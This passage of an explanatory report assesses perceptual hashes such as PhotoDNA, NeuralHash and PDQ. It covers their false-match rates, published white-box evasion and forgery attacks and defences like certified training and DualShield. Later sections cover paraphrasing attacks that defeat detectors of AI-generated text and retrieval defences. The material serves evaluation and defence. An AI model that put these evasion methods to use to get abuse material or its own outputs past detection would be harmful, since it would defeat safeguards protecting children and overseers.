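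PhotoDNA did better at the stricter of Steinebach's two recommended thresholds. Among the faces, it produced one false match at 150, with a distance of 144, and 32 at 175. These results are compatible with earlier work that found no false matches below 200, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present them as contradicting it. At the rate they measured for 175, Steinebach's roughly 98 million comparisons would have produced about 0.15 false matches on average, so he would probably have found none even if all his pictures had been faces.

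The paper also estimates how often images would collide in larger collections of faces:

| Function and pictures | 1 million images | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, plain faces | 0.06% | 0.55% | 5.46% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred | 1.48% | 13.84% | 77.51% |
| PhotoDNA at 150, plain faces | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| PhotoDNA at 175, plain faces | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

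Each of these figures, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call false positive rates, is the share of images that falsely match at least one other image in the same collection. Like *N* × *p*, this share grows with the collection even though the rate per comparison stays the same. A service compares uploads with its list, not with one another, so the relevant column depends on the size of the list, not the number of uploads. For NCMEC's list, the ten-million column is the closest.

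Even that column is calculated as if the list and the uploads were all portraits like those in the test. The celebrity photographs are mostly frontal, and more than 70% show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that real abuse material may be more varied and produce fewer errors. They asked organisations with access to such material to help with a direct test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

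They also counted missed copies and reported much higher miss rates than Steinebach. The celebrity set contains at least 4,629 images that they considered duplicates or similar enough that they should match. NeuralHash missed about two-thirds of them, and PhotoDNA missed 24% at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175. But the NeuralHash test counted only identical codes as matches, and the "duplicates" included separate photographs of a person in a very similar pose, which many people would call different pictures. Steinebach's detection rates of 98% and above are a better guide to ordinary recompressed copies.

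### One in 50 billion, and one in a trillion

Public debate about these systems has relied on much lower error rates. In December 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's rate of false positives was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this estimate to testimony that Hany Farid, who helped to develop PhotoDNA, gave to the US Congress in 2019. Farid did not explain there how he got the number. The same number had appeared as a design goal in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid wrote that any suitable technology must misclassify an image no more than once in 50 billion. No published test shows that PhotoDNA meets that goal.

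The Commission's sentence is also unclear about what the 50 billion are. If they are comparisons, the claim is nearly right for a strict threshold. The measured rate there, one false match in 20.5 billion pairs of faces, is only about two and a half times the claimed rate, and one false match is too few to show that the rates differ. But at a threshold of 175, the measured rate is about 80 times the claimed one.

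The 2008 wording, however, refers to images. This means that at most one harmless image in 50 billion may match anything on the list, which for ten million items requires *p* to be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The rate in the face test was some 25 million times higher, even at the strict threshold. Supporting the claim by direct testing would require running about 150 billion harmless images against the list without one false match, and nobody has published anything close to that.

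Steinebach reports an even bolder claim from an NCMEC study, of fewer than one false match in a trillion with less than 2% of copies missed. He suspected that the figure mixed measurements with mathematical assumptions. His own cropping results rule out achieving both rates at once unless the copies are only mildly changed.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel find their results in line with Meta's published false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024. The agreement probably means little, because a rate after appeals is presumably a share of the items Meta acted on, while the researchers' rate is a share of all images in a collection.

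Apple instead gave a figure per account, putting the chance that its system would wrongly flag a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. That figure depends on how many matches Apple required before a review. In a published assessment of the system's security, Apple said that it expected to start with 30 and that this number included a "drastic safety margin", according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*.

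Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* reconstructs how Apple decided how many matches should trigger an alarm. Apple had measured three false matches per 100 million photographs. To be cautious, it assumed one per million and a photo library larger than any existing user's. It then chose a number of matches high enough to keep the chance of a false alarm below one in a trillion.

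The arithmetic is sound if false matches are independent. At one false match per million photographs, an account would need nearly six million photographs before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. But photographs in one library are rarely independent. Parents take thousands of pictures of the same child, often several within a second, and if one of them resembles a listed image, those taken just before or after it may too.

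The false match rate may also differ between users. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objected that Apple had said almost nothing about its 100.5 million test photographs, except that about 500,000 were pornographic, and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike. The face results support the second objection. In the worst case, a list of one million portraits would falsely match about 0.06% of a user's portraits, so an account would need only about 10,000 such photographs, instead of six million, to reach the same one-in-a-trillion risk. Real lists are more varied, so the true figure should lie between the two, but Apple's average does not show how the rate varies between users.

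Educated Guesswork notes that Apple also planned to run images flagged by NeuralHash through a second perceptual hash before its staff reviewed them. An innocent picture would have been wrongly reported only if it matched under both hashes and the reviewer also missed the error, so a wrongful report would have been much less likely than a false match. By the time of the face tests, Apple had dropped the plan, although NeuralHash remains on its devices.

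Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel informed Apple and Microsoft before publishing. They say that Apple reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking into solutions. Apple had already replaced the NeuralHash model on its computers around the end of 2023, without explanation. The new version produced the same 12 collisions on plain faces and many more on blurred ones. They report "constructive discussions" with Microsoft and confirm that their findings apply to the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

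## How well does it hold up against people who are trying to fool it?

Error rates measured on ordinary pictures, such as ones trimmed for a website, are a poor guide to how well a hash function withstands attackers, because attackers look for the changes it handles worst. Someone whose abuse image has been blocked may try to fool the function, and can keep altering the image until it gets through.

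### What attackers know and what they want

A white-box attacker knows a hash function's full design and can run and analyse it in private. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the result, which may be the hash or only whether the service removed the picture. In a transfer attack, someone alters a picture to fool a hash function they understand, hoping it will also fool a different one.

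Meta published PDQ, so anyone can mount a white-box attack on it, meaning one that uses full knowledge of the algorithm. Microsoft shares PhotoDNA only under non-disclosure agreements. Apple also kept NeuralHash private, but outsiders extracted a copy from its devices, and in 2021 and 2022 researchers used that copy to show that they could evade detection and forge matches.

To evade detection, an attacker needs to know only the hash function, since they already have the picture. Forging a match also requires a listed item or its hash. This makes forgery harder in practice than the laboratory results below suggest, because holding a listed abuse image is a crime and services keep the hashes confidential. It would become easier if the list leaked or if every phone carried a copy of it.

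Evasion harms the person in the picture, or whoever the material puts at risk, while a forged match can harm the owner of the account where the picture turns up. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that forged matches can overload the system or get legitimate pictures removed. It also points out that some services keep a list of approved pictures, and a harmful picture forged to match one of those would pass unchecked.

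An attacker may also try to get a harmless item onto the list, through a false submission or a dishonest insider. Everyone who posts that item is then affected. A stronger hash function doesn't help, because the item correctly matches an entry that shouldn't be on the list.

### Evading and forging in the 2026 benchmark

After testing ordinary edits, Kazempourradi and colleagues deliberately attacked 100 registered pictures per setting. They limited how much the attacker could change any colour value on the usual 256-level scale, where a change of two levels is invisible. An evasion counted only if the real function no longer matched the finished picture at the 10⁻⁷ false match rate. A forged match counted only if the chosen target became the closest item on the whole list and fell within the threshold.

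| Function | White-box evasion, changes of up to 2 levels | Forged match, changes of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge | 100% | 100% |
| SSCD | 100% | 97% |
| DINOv2 (smaller version) | 100% | 36% |
| OpenCLIP, a general-purpose image network | 100% | 5% |
| PDQ | 22% | 6%, even with changes of up to 16 levels |

PDQ was harder to evade than pHash, but attacks still succeeded 56% of the time at four levels and 97% at eight. Against pHash, they succeeded 74% of the time at only two levels.

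Attacks rarely forged a PDQ match, even at 16 levels, which damages the picture considerably. Forging a match was easy against the two copy-detection descriptors, and the attack on the challenge winner worked 87% of the time at only four levels. The researchers judged forgeries at a looser threshold than evasions (10⁻⁶), so the forgery figures are, if anything, too high for a service that uses the stricter threshold.

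In the transfer test, the researchers altered pictures to fool DINOv2, SSCD and OpenCLIP together, then tried them on every function. As expected, the pictures evaded DINOv2 and SSCD. Among the functions that weren't targeted, the challenge winner missed only 10% of the altered pictures and PDQ missed none. With 100 pictures, PDQ's true miss rate could still be about 3%, but a function that differs enough from the public ones clearly gets some protection from an attacker who cannot study it.

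That protection is less useful for sound and video, where simple edits work as well as sophisticated attacks. A white-box attack on CLAP, a neural network that describes what a recording sounds like, evaded it on all 60 tracks, but Chromaprint still matched every altered track. However, changes in pitch or tempo smaller than those in the ordinary tests defeated Chromaprint and the other conventional audio fingerprints, and anyone with an audio editor can make such changes. For video, white-box attacks evaded the neural descriptors on all 30 clips, while the hand-designed hashes matched every clip. A small crop then defeated those hashes on most clips, which left no video method that withstood both the attacks and the crop.

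Kazempourradi and colleagues say their attacks were simple and their samples small. A more determined attacker should do at least as well against the same hash functions.

### Why a tolerant function is easier to forge

SSCD and the challenge winner, the functions that recognised the most edited copies in the previous tests, are also the easiest to forge. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute both results to one property.

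A descriptor's numbers have to change gradually as a picture changes, or it couldn't recognise the picture after a crop or a change of colour. A white-box attacker can use that gradual change to tell whether each small alteration has brought a harmless picture closer to the target. An attacker has much less to go on with PDQ, because each of its bits is either 0 or 1 and a small alteration usually changes none of them.

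A forger also has more to do than an evader. Suppose that two PDQ codes match if they differ in at most 31 of their 256 bits, the limit that the benchmark used for video frames. An altered copy starts at a distance of about 0, and it escapes once any 32 bits have changed. Two unrelated pictures start about 128 bits apart:

```
to evade:  change any 32 bits
to forge:  correct about 97 particular bits (128 − 31)
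```

The forger must also avoid disturbing the bits that already agree.

Functions that tolerate more editing tend to be easier to forge, but there are exceptions. The larger version of DINOv2 came close to SSCD at recognising edited copies, yet the smaller version was much harder to forge. Hand-designed functions are not always hard to forge either, as PhotoDNA shows.

### PhotoDNA in March 2026

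PhotoDNA's secret design protected it for most of its history. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function that gives the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large collection of test images. They used this description to carry out white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the function works, and confirmed the results on PhotoDNA itself.

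Researchers found that they could alter a picture so that it looked the same to a person but PhotoDNA no longer matched it, and could make one picture match another that looked quite different. Success rates were at or near 100%, and the attacks took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches, whereas the new ones can produce identical hashes. A service cannot stop a forgery with an identical hash by tightening its matching threshold.

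Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use, according to the trade publication CyberInsider. The researchers had told Microsoft about the attacks before publishing.

Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is "unreliable for the detection of illicit content". That is fair when a capable person sets out to evade it. But PhotoDNA is mostly used against people who re-post files as they found them, and the tens of millions of repeated files that NCMEC receives each year suggest that many offenders don't disguise them. The paper shows that disguising a file would take little effort, but it doesn't measure how many people do it. That number could rise quickly if someone turned the method into a simple tool.

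They also write that it is now easy to incriminate someone by sending them a forged picture. A reviewer who opened the picture would see something harmless, so the danger is greatest where a service acts on matches without looking at the files, as Amazon did with its training data, or where forged pictures arrive faster than reviewers can open them. Deryck and colleagues are most worried about scanning on users' own devices, which would involve billions of private pictures a day and let anyone willing to take a phone apart get a large list of hashes.

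### The case that the deployed hashes are fairly robust

Madden and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They argued that earlier studies had given attackers unrealistic freedom, so they tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against a black-box attacker who could make at most 5,000 queries per picture and had to keep the visible distortion low.

In tests on 100 photographs, no attempt to forge a match succeeded against any of the three hash functions. Evasion succeeded at most 1% of the time against PDQ and 28% against NeuralHash, but against PhotoDNA it succeeded for up to 92% of pictures. The paper's general verdict of "notable robustness" therefore doesn't fit its results for PhotoDNA, the most widely used function.

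The studies disagree mainly because they tested different attackers. An earlier black-box study that Madden and colleagues cite used the same distortion limit and evaded PDQ on 73% of pictures, but it allowed up to eight million queries. A white-box attacker doesn't need to query anyone else's system. Madden and colleagues justified the black-box assumption on the grounds that companies keep their designs secret. This reasoning never applied to PDQ, and since March 2026 secrecy has been a weak assumption for PhotoDNA.

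In another respect, their attacker was stronger than a real one would be. It received the exact hash after every query, while a person uploading to a real service sees at most that a picture has disappeared. Repeating that thousands of times with an illegal picture would also carry a high risk of arrest.

They also define success differently. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if more than 30% of the code's bits had changed, which for PDQ means at least 77 bits. A service using the 31-bit threshold above would miss a picture once 32 bits had changed, so their 1% understates how often a strict service would be evaded. Their objection to earlier work on forgery is sounder. One study had reported forging PDQ matches every time, but it allowed about four times the distortion and accepted codes that differed from the target in up to 30% of their bits. A service with a 31-bit threshold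 would have rejected many of those forgeries. Thresholds vary widely in other research too. Yang and colleagues, following earlier work, let PDQ codes differ in as many as 90 bits.

Together, the studies suggest that PDQ resists forgery well but resists evasion only by people who cannot or do not study it. PhotoDNA now resists neither once the attacker has a description of the function. Hiding a design delays such attacks, in PhotoDNA's case by about 16 years.

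Madden and colleagues also proposed a defence: flipping some bits of each hash at random so that an attacker cannot learn reliably from repeated queries. Flipping a tenth of the bits cut the best evasion rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But for PDQ, it would put even an unedited copy about 26 bits from its own entry, using up most of a 31-bit allowance. The defence also doesn't hinder an attacker who computes the hashes privately.

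### Training a hash that cannot be evaded

A more direct approach is to train a neural hash on attacked pictures so that it resists those attacks, though this doesn't guarantee that it will resist new ones. In *DINOHash*, Singhi, Gupta and Struppek (2025) did this with a hash intended for tracing AI-generated images, and presented it as resistant to adversarial attack. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used white-box attacks to evade it on every picture they tried, although they allowed larger changes to the pictures than the October benchmark did.

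Certified training aims for a mathematical guarantee against evasion. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the codes of an existing function such as PhotoDNA, then checked each test picture against every possible change up to a given size. The check tracks the range each value could take. If a colour value of 100 may change by up to 8, its range is 92 to 108, and a step in the network that doubles it gives a range of 184 to 216. The program carries these ranges through all the layers and ends with a range for each number in the code. If every code in those ranges is within the match threshold, no change up to that size can evade the hash, whatever method the attacker uses.

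Yang and colleagues certified every test photograph against changes of up to eight levels per colour value, the size of change at which PDQ failed 97% of the time in the benchmark. A network trained in the usual way on attacked pictures could be certified for only 0.01% of the test photographs. The guarantee did little to reduce accuracy in everyday use. Their hash averaged 0.98 at telling edited copies from unrelated pictures, against 0.93 for PhotoDNA, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

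The guarantee is narrower than it first appears:

- It holds for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which is the size the network takes in.
- It covers changes to colour values. Yang and colleagues measured how the hash copes with crops and rotations but certified nothing about them.
- The proof against forged matches exists only for small images of handwritten digits, where they certified about 95%. The method was too slow for the larger network they used on photographs. In actual attacks on photographs, which allowed bigger changes, 19% of forgeries still succeeded, compared with 90% against an unprotected network.

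An operator would also have to replace its hash function, which is impossible for entries whose original files nobody kept.

### Protecting a hash that is already in use

Sun and colleagues designed DualShield, published in August 2026, to avoid that problem. It changes the process around the hash function without changing the function itself.

One defense has two parts. At matching time, the service adds random noise to the upload and to the listed picture, compares the noisy versions, repeats this many times and goes with the majority. If an attacker has nudged a picture just across the match boundary, most of the noisy versions will fall back on the matching side. In the second part, called hardening, the picture's owner alters it slightly so that its copies will sit well inside the boundary, and publishes only the altered version.

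Across eight neural hashes, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time without protection, 43.8% with the noisy comparisons alone, and 11.8% with both parts of DualShield. Black-box success fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. The 11.8% is an average across three limits on how much the attacker could change the picture. White-box attacks succeeded less than 0.1% of the time at the smallest limit, 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest, where the altered pictures were visibly degraded. These are good results, because even the smallest limit allows a change of about 12 levels per colour value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

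One of the eight hashes, the PDQ version of Yang and colleagues' network, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, so its perfect score against evasion is meaningless. Leaving it out raises the 11.8% figure to 13.5%. The PhotoDNA version wrongly matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. On a list of ten million items, that rate would give each harmless picture about 590,000 false matches. Sun and colleagues used the same threshold for all eight hashes, and it may have been a bad choice for these two. They tested each of the other hashes on only 2,000 unrelated pairs, far too few to tell whether DualShield keeps false matches as rare as a long list requires.

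Protection against attack also made some hashes worse at matching copies with ordinary edits. SSCD alone missed 0.5% of mildly edited copies, but with DualShield it missed 23.6%, mostly after crops and rotations. Ordinary edits are much more common than white-box attacks, so a service that added DualShield to SSCD could easily lose more matches than it gained.

#### What a certified radius of 0.3 means

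Sun and colleagues also report that DualShield has a certified radius of about 0.3, which guarantees that no smaller change to the upload can turn a match into a miss. They measure the size of a change by squaring the change in every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. A total change of 0.3, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by about 0.09 of a level. An ordinary image file can only store whole levels, so in practice the guarantee covers changes of one level to about 5,800 of the values, or fewer than one in a hundred. Moving every value by two levels gives a total change of about 7, which is 23 times the guaranteed radius of 0.3. A change of that size is still invisible, and it was enough to evade every learned descriptor in the benchmark.

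The radius comes from the noisy comparisons. Sun and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and made 5,000 comparisons per pair. If all 5,000 match, the true probability of a match is at least 99.86%, with 99.9% confidence. On the normal curve, 99.86% lies 2.993 standard deviations above the middle, and the radius is that number times the size of the noise:

```
radius = 0.1 × 2.993 = 0.2993
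```

Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly 0.2993, the highest score possible with 5,000 comparisons at this noise level, so the figure reflects the limits of the test more than the strength of any particular hash. In practice, the hashes usually withstood much larger changes. But for changes beyond 0.3, the only evidence comes from attacks that have already been tried, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may be stronger.

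The certificate does not cover crops or rotations. Turning a picture by two degrees shifts almost every edge in it, so many colour values change by far more than the radius allows, even though a viewer would hardly notice.

#### Why it comes too late for most listed items

Hardening works because the attacker sees only the hardened version, never the original. It can't protect a harmful picture already in circulation, because people have the unhardened file and will keep copying and altering it, and nobody can recall those copies. This is true of almost everything on the lists of abuse material and terrorist propaganda. The noisy comparisons can still be used for such items, but without hardening, white-box attackers succeeded 43.8% of the time.

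Even that requires the listed picture itself, or a large set of hashes computed in advance from noisy copies of it, because the service adds fresh noise to the picture each time. Companies that receive only one hash per item have neither.

An AI company is in a better position with its own image generator, because it could harden every picture before the user receives it, without knowing which ones will later turn out to be dangerous. This would also alter all the harmless pictures, and for some hashes, hardening left visible changes in texture. Anyone running a generator on their own computer could skip this step.

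## Can it catch dangerous AI outputs that are reworded or generated afresh?

Instead of disguising a listed file to evade a hash list, a person with an AI generator can ask for a new picture, text or program that serves the same purpose. A hash identifies one particular expression, such as certain words in a certain order. But instructions are dangerous because of what a reader can do with them, and a program is dangerous because of what it does when it runs, so many different expressions can pose the same danger.

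Image generators are designed to produce new images. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) explain in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the dominant kind, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the request remains. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, even for the same request. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two long answers to the same question rarely have the same wording.

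Code and designs are just as easy to alter. A programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. An engineer can redraw a machine part in a different file format and still make a working part from the new file.

### How much of the harm comes from copies?

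Matching does catch copies of known items, and these may be most of what people share. NCMEC's figures support this for abuse imagery, since about 62% of the files it received in 2025 were duplicates.

How far the reply holds depends on how often each item appears. Suppose an item appears *n* times in all, a reviewer lists it after the first *k* appearances, and the system has a detection rate of *d* from then on:

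```
share of appearances caught = d × (n − k) / n
```

If a picture is uploaded 1,000 times, a reviewer adds it to the hash list after the tenth upload, and the system detects 95% of later uploads, it catches 94% of the total. If 1,000 different pictures are uploaded once each, the system misses all of them, however good the hash function is.

Catching 94% of copies also prevents more harm with some kinds of material than with others. An abuse image harms the child again each time someone views it, so removing most copies prevents much of the harm. But a capable person needs to read weapon instructions only once. A generator can supply them privately, in wording that nobody has listed, and the reader has no reason to upload them anywhere.

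The case for hash matching is therefore strong for pictures and propaganda, which do harm by circulating, but weak for most instructions. However, people may trust a manual that others have used more than a fresh answer from a chatbot, and if they keep reposting that manual, it is reasonable to add its hash to a list.

### AI-generated abuse images

The IWF recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. With videos included, the AI-generated total was 8,029, up 14% on the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so more than 3,400 must have been videos.

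The number of images has since risen quickly. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. (This 2025 total is slightly lower than the 4,586 above, but not by enough to affect the trend.) If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 2.8 times the 2025 total.

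These counts cover only what analysts found and confirmed, so they are a poor guide to how much people are making. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, warns in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that figures from hotlines such as the IWF reflect detection and reporting rather than the true volume of abuse. The totals also depend on where analysts look. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2023 IWF study that found more than 20,000 apparently AI-made explicit pictures on one dark-web forum over a month, although most of those that analysts assessed were not illegal.

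A newly generated image can go on a hash list only after a user, an analyst or an automatic classifier finds it and a reviewer confirms what it shows. British law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if it is indistinguishable from one, and the IWF adds such images to its main hash list. It keeps cartoon-style and other non-photographic images on a separate list. NCMEC also offers companies a list of AI-generated abuse material, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*.

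Once an AI-generated image is on a hash list, matching works as well for it as for any photograph, but the entry won't match the next image generated from the same request. The IWF sees people generating large sets of images of the same child. A set of 500 needs 500 entries and, at NCMEC's standard of at least three reviews per item, at least 1,500 reviews. This effort is worthwhile if people trade the set for years, but largely wasted if the creator never shares most of it.

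The IWF also often sees new images of children whose abuse is already well documented. A child's earlier images may all be on the list, but a new one won't match them because a hash describes the whole image, not the face in it.

Some AI-generated images are partly copies. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe tools that alter selected areas of an existing photograph and leave the rest unchanged. If someone uses such a tool to change a small area of a listed abuse image, a perceptual hash may still match it. But offenders also turn innocent photographs of real children into abuse images. If such an image is then listed, a parent who posts the original photograph could set off a false alarm.

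### Matching text by wording and by meaning

Two texts can be much more similar in wording than in meaning, or the reverse. The table compares the harmless advice "Water the tomatoes early in the morning before the sun gets hot" with three other sentences. Each sentence is split into overlapping pairs of neighbouring words, such as "water the" and "the tomatoes", and the third column shows how many of the distinct pairs across the two sentences appear in both.

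| Compared with | Same SHA-256 digest? | Word pairs in common | Same advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the tomatoes early in the morning before the sun gets too hot. | No | 10 of 13 (77%) | Yes |
| Never water the tomatoes early in the morning before the sun gets hot. | No | 11 of 12 (92%) | No |
| Give tomato plants a drink at dawn, while it is still cool. | No | 0 of 22 (0%) | Yes |

A cryptographic hash misses all three, because it finds only text that someone has copied character for character.

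Overlap hashes estimate how much wording two texts share without comparing them in full. One such method, MinHash, gives every word pair a random-looking number and keeps the smallest number in each text. Together, the original sentence and the first variant contain 13 different pairs, each equally likely to have the smallest number. If the pair with the smallest number is one of the 10 they share, both sentences keep the same number, which happens with probability 10/13. MinHash repeats this with, say, 128 different numberings and counts the matches. For these two sentences, it would find about 98 matches, or 77%.

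SimHash, another overlap method, produces one short code per text. Each word or phrase contributes a 0 or a 1 at every position in the code, and SimHash keeps the more common value at each position. Two texts that share most of their phrases get codes that differ in few positions, so a program can compare the codes as it would two pHash codes.

Both methods work well on reposted text with a few changes, and AI developers use them to remove near-duplicates from training data. They fail on the paraphrase, which shares no word pair with the original. They also score the sentence with the opposite advice higher than the one with the same advice.

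Embeddings are meant to compare texts by meaning. A neural network is trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar long lists of numbers, and a program measures the angle between two lists, as SSCD does for pictures. A good embedding would put the sentence about dawn close to the original. It would probably put the "never" sentence close too, because the topic and nearly all the words are the same.

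The danger of a text often depends on details that barely affect its embedding. A working set of dangerous instructions may be embedded close to a version with a mistake that makes it fail, a safety warning or a textbook page. A strict similarity threshold would miss many paraphrases, and a loose one would flag text written by students and safety officers.

### Searching a provider's own answers

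Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a detection method on this kind of comparison in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. The method is meant to detect whether a language model wrote a text, not whether the text is dangerous. The company that runs the model stores every answer the model gives. When someone submits a suspect text, the company searches for the closest stored answer and reports a match if the two are similar enough.

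Krishna and colleagues showed why such a search might be needed by training a model to paraphrase. Its rewriting cut the success rate of DetectGPT, a well-known detector at the time, from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%. They then searched a database of 15 million stored answers and found between 80% and 97% of the paraphrased ones, depending on the setting, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts.

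A 1% false alarm rate over 15 million stored answers means roughly one false match per 1.5 billion comparisons, if false matches don't cluster. But a large provider would store far more answers. With 15 billion, the same rate per comparison would produce an average of ten false matches for every harmless text. The provider would need a stricter threshold, which would find fewer paraphrases. Storing only answers that a reviewer had judged dangerous would keep the database small, but someone would have to discover each answer first, as with any hash list.

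Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues tested this defence later in 2023 in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They found that paraphrasing a text several times could defeat every kind of detector they tried, including retrieval, even for passages of around 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The text's quality fell only slightly. Both papers used the models of 2023, so their exact rates are now mostly out of date. Today's models rewrite text much more fluently, which makes it easier to disguise, but better embeddings also make reworded text easier to find.

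A different model might independently answer the same dangerous question with text that resembles a stored answer. Krishna and colleagues would count a match as an error, because the text didn't come from the provider's model, but the match would be useful to someone trying to detect dangerous instructions. Used that way, a search by meaning works less like hash matching and more like a classifier that has the listed texts as its examples.

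The method covers only answers that a provider has stored. No provider has a record of the answers when people run a model on their own computers. The method also requires providers to retain their users' conversations, which reduces those users' privacy.

### Redesigned proteins

Researchers have tested for the same problem in biology, where companies that make DNA to order compare customers' orders with sequences known to be dangerous. This is a search for similar sequences, not hashing in the strict sense, but it has the same weakness because a protein's danger comes from its function, and proteins with different sequences can have similar functions.

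Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software would recognise proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025). At first, the software could not do so reliably. The researchers then worked with its developers on an update, after which the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their original function.

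The result is encouraging because it shows that a similarity search can sometimes be improved to cover versions that nobody has listed. However, about 3% of the most worrying versions still passed, and the researchers judged function from computer predictions without making the proteins.

DNA screening also has an advantage over text matching. A customer has to place an order with a company before a design becomes a physical molecule, so a company that screens orders can check the design at that point. Written instructions are usable as soon as someone reads them.

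### Classifiers for pictures that nobody has listed

A classifier judges what a picture shows instead of checking whether it matches a listed image. OpenAI released one for abuse images, including AI-generated ones, on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Organisations that OpenAI approves can use it for free. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test it on restricted data from past cases.

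A classifier's precision is the proportion of flagged pictures that really show abuse, which is equivalent to Amazon's share of genuine alarms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer of the pictures its users upload than the existing tool, while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged picture would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

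Three companies also tried the classifier before its release. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The 72% is not directly comparable with the 0.4% of Amazon's hash alarms that turned out to be real, because Amazon had chosen a loose threshold, while fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags.

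ROOST points out that a classifier's precision in a test can differ greatly from its precision in real traffic. For example, a hypothetical classifier might detect 85% of abusive pictures and wrongly flag one harmless picture in a thousand. In a test set where half the pictures are abusive, 99.9% of its flags would be right. If a service received ten million pictures, of which 100 were abusive, the same classifier would flag 85 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

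OpenAI published a model card with the classifier, describing how it was built and how well it performs. The card was the first for a classifier of this kind, and it includes some poor results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST adds that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

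Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, which seems right, because other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures and may do worse. The gap could also affect hash lists. If services rely on classifiers to find new material, fewer images of the children whom the classifiers miss will reach a reviewer and be added to the list.

Classifiers and hash lists work best together. A classifier flags a new picture, a reviewer confirms it, and the hash then finds later copies using little computation and with much less doubt about what they show. ROOST's moderation software, Coop, supports both kinds of check and sends the results to the same reviewers.

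A classifier can also assess text by its meaning, and a provider can run one on each answer before the user receives it. This gives the provider a chance to stop a dangerous answer the first time a model generates it, before its hash could be on any list.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in a picture or recording that a matching program can read later. A provider can add one to everything its generator makes, so even a new output carries it, and nobody has to find and list the output first.

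Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks and fingerprints (their term for perceptual hashes and learned descriptors) on the same altered pictures. The two methods failed in different ways, and at least one worked on 69% of the copies. Fingerprints recognised more of the altered audio than watermarks did, but less of the altered video.

Watermark readers also raise false alarms. The detectors for TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of pictures that had none. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for an expected key instead, and they set this check so that an unmarked picture has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing for each key. A service that doesn't know which key to expect may have to try many, and each one adds a chance of a false match, as each entry in a long hash list does. If it tries a million keys, it can expect up to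 one false match for each unmarked picture.

Watermarking can also interfere with hash matching. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC code, a perceptual hash defined in an international standard, so much that 62.0% of pictures no longer matched their originals. A provider that uses both methods should compute the hash after adding the watermark.

Even a perfect watermark would show only where an output came from. A generator puts the same kind of mark on a birthday card as on an abuse image, so someone still has to judge the content. Investigators can then use the mark's key to find the provider's record of the output, if the provider kept one.

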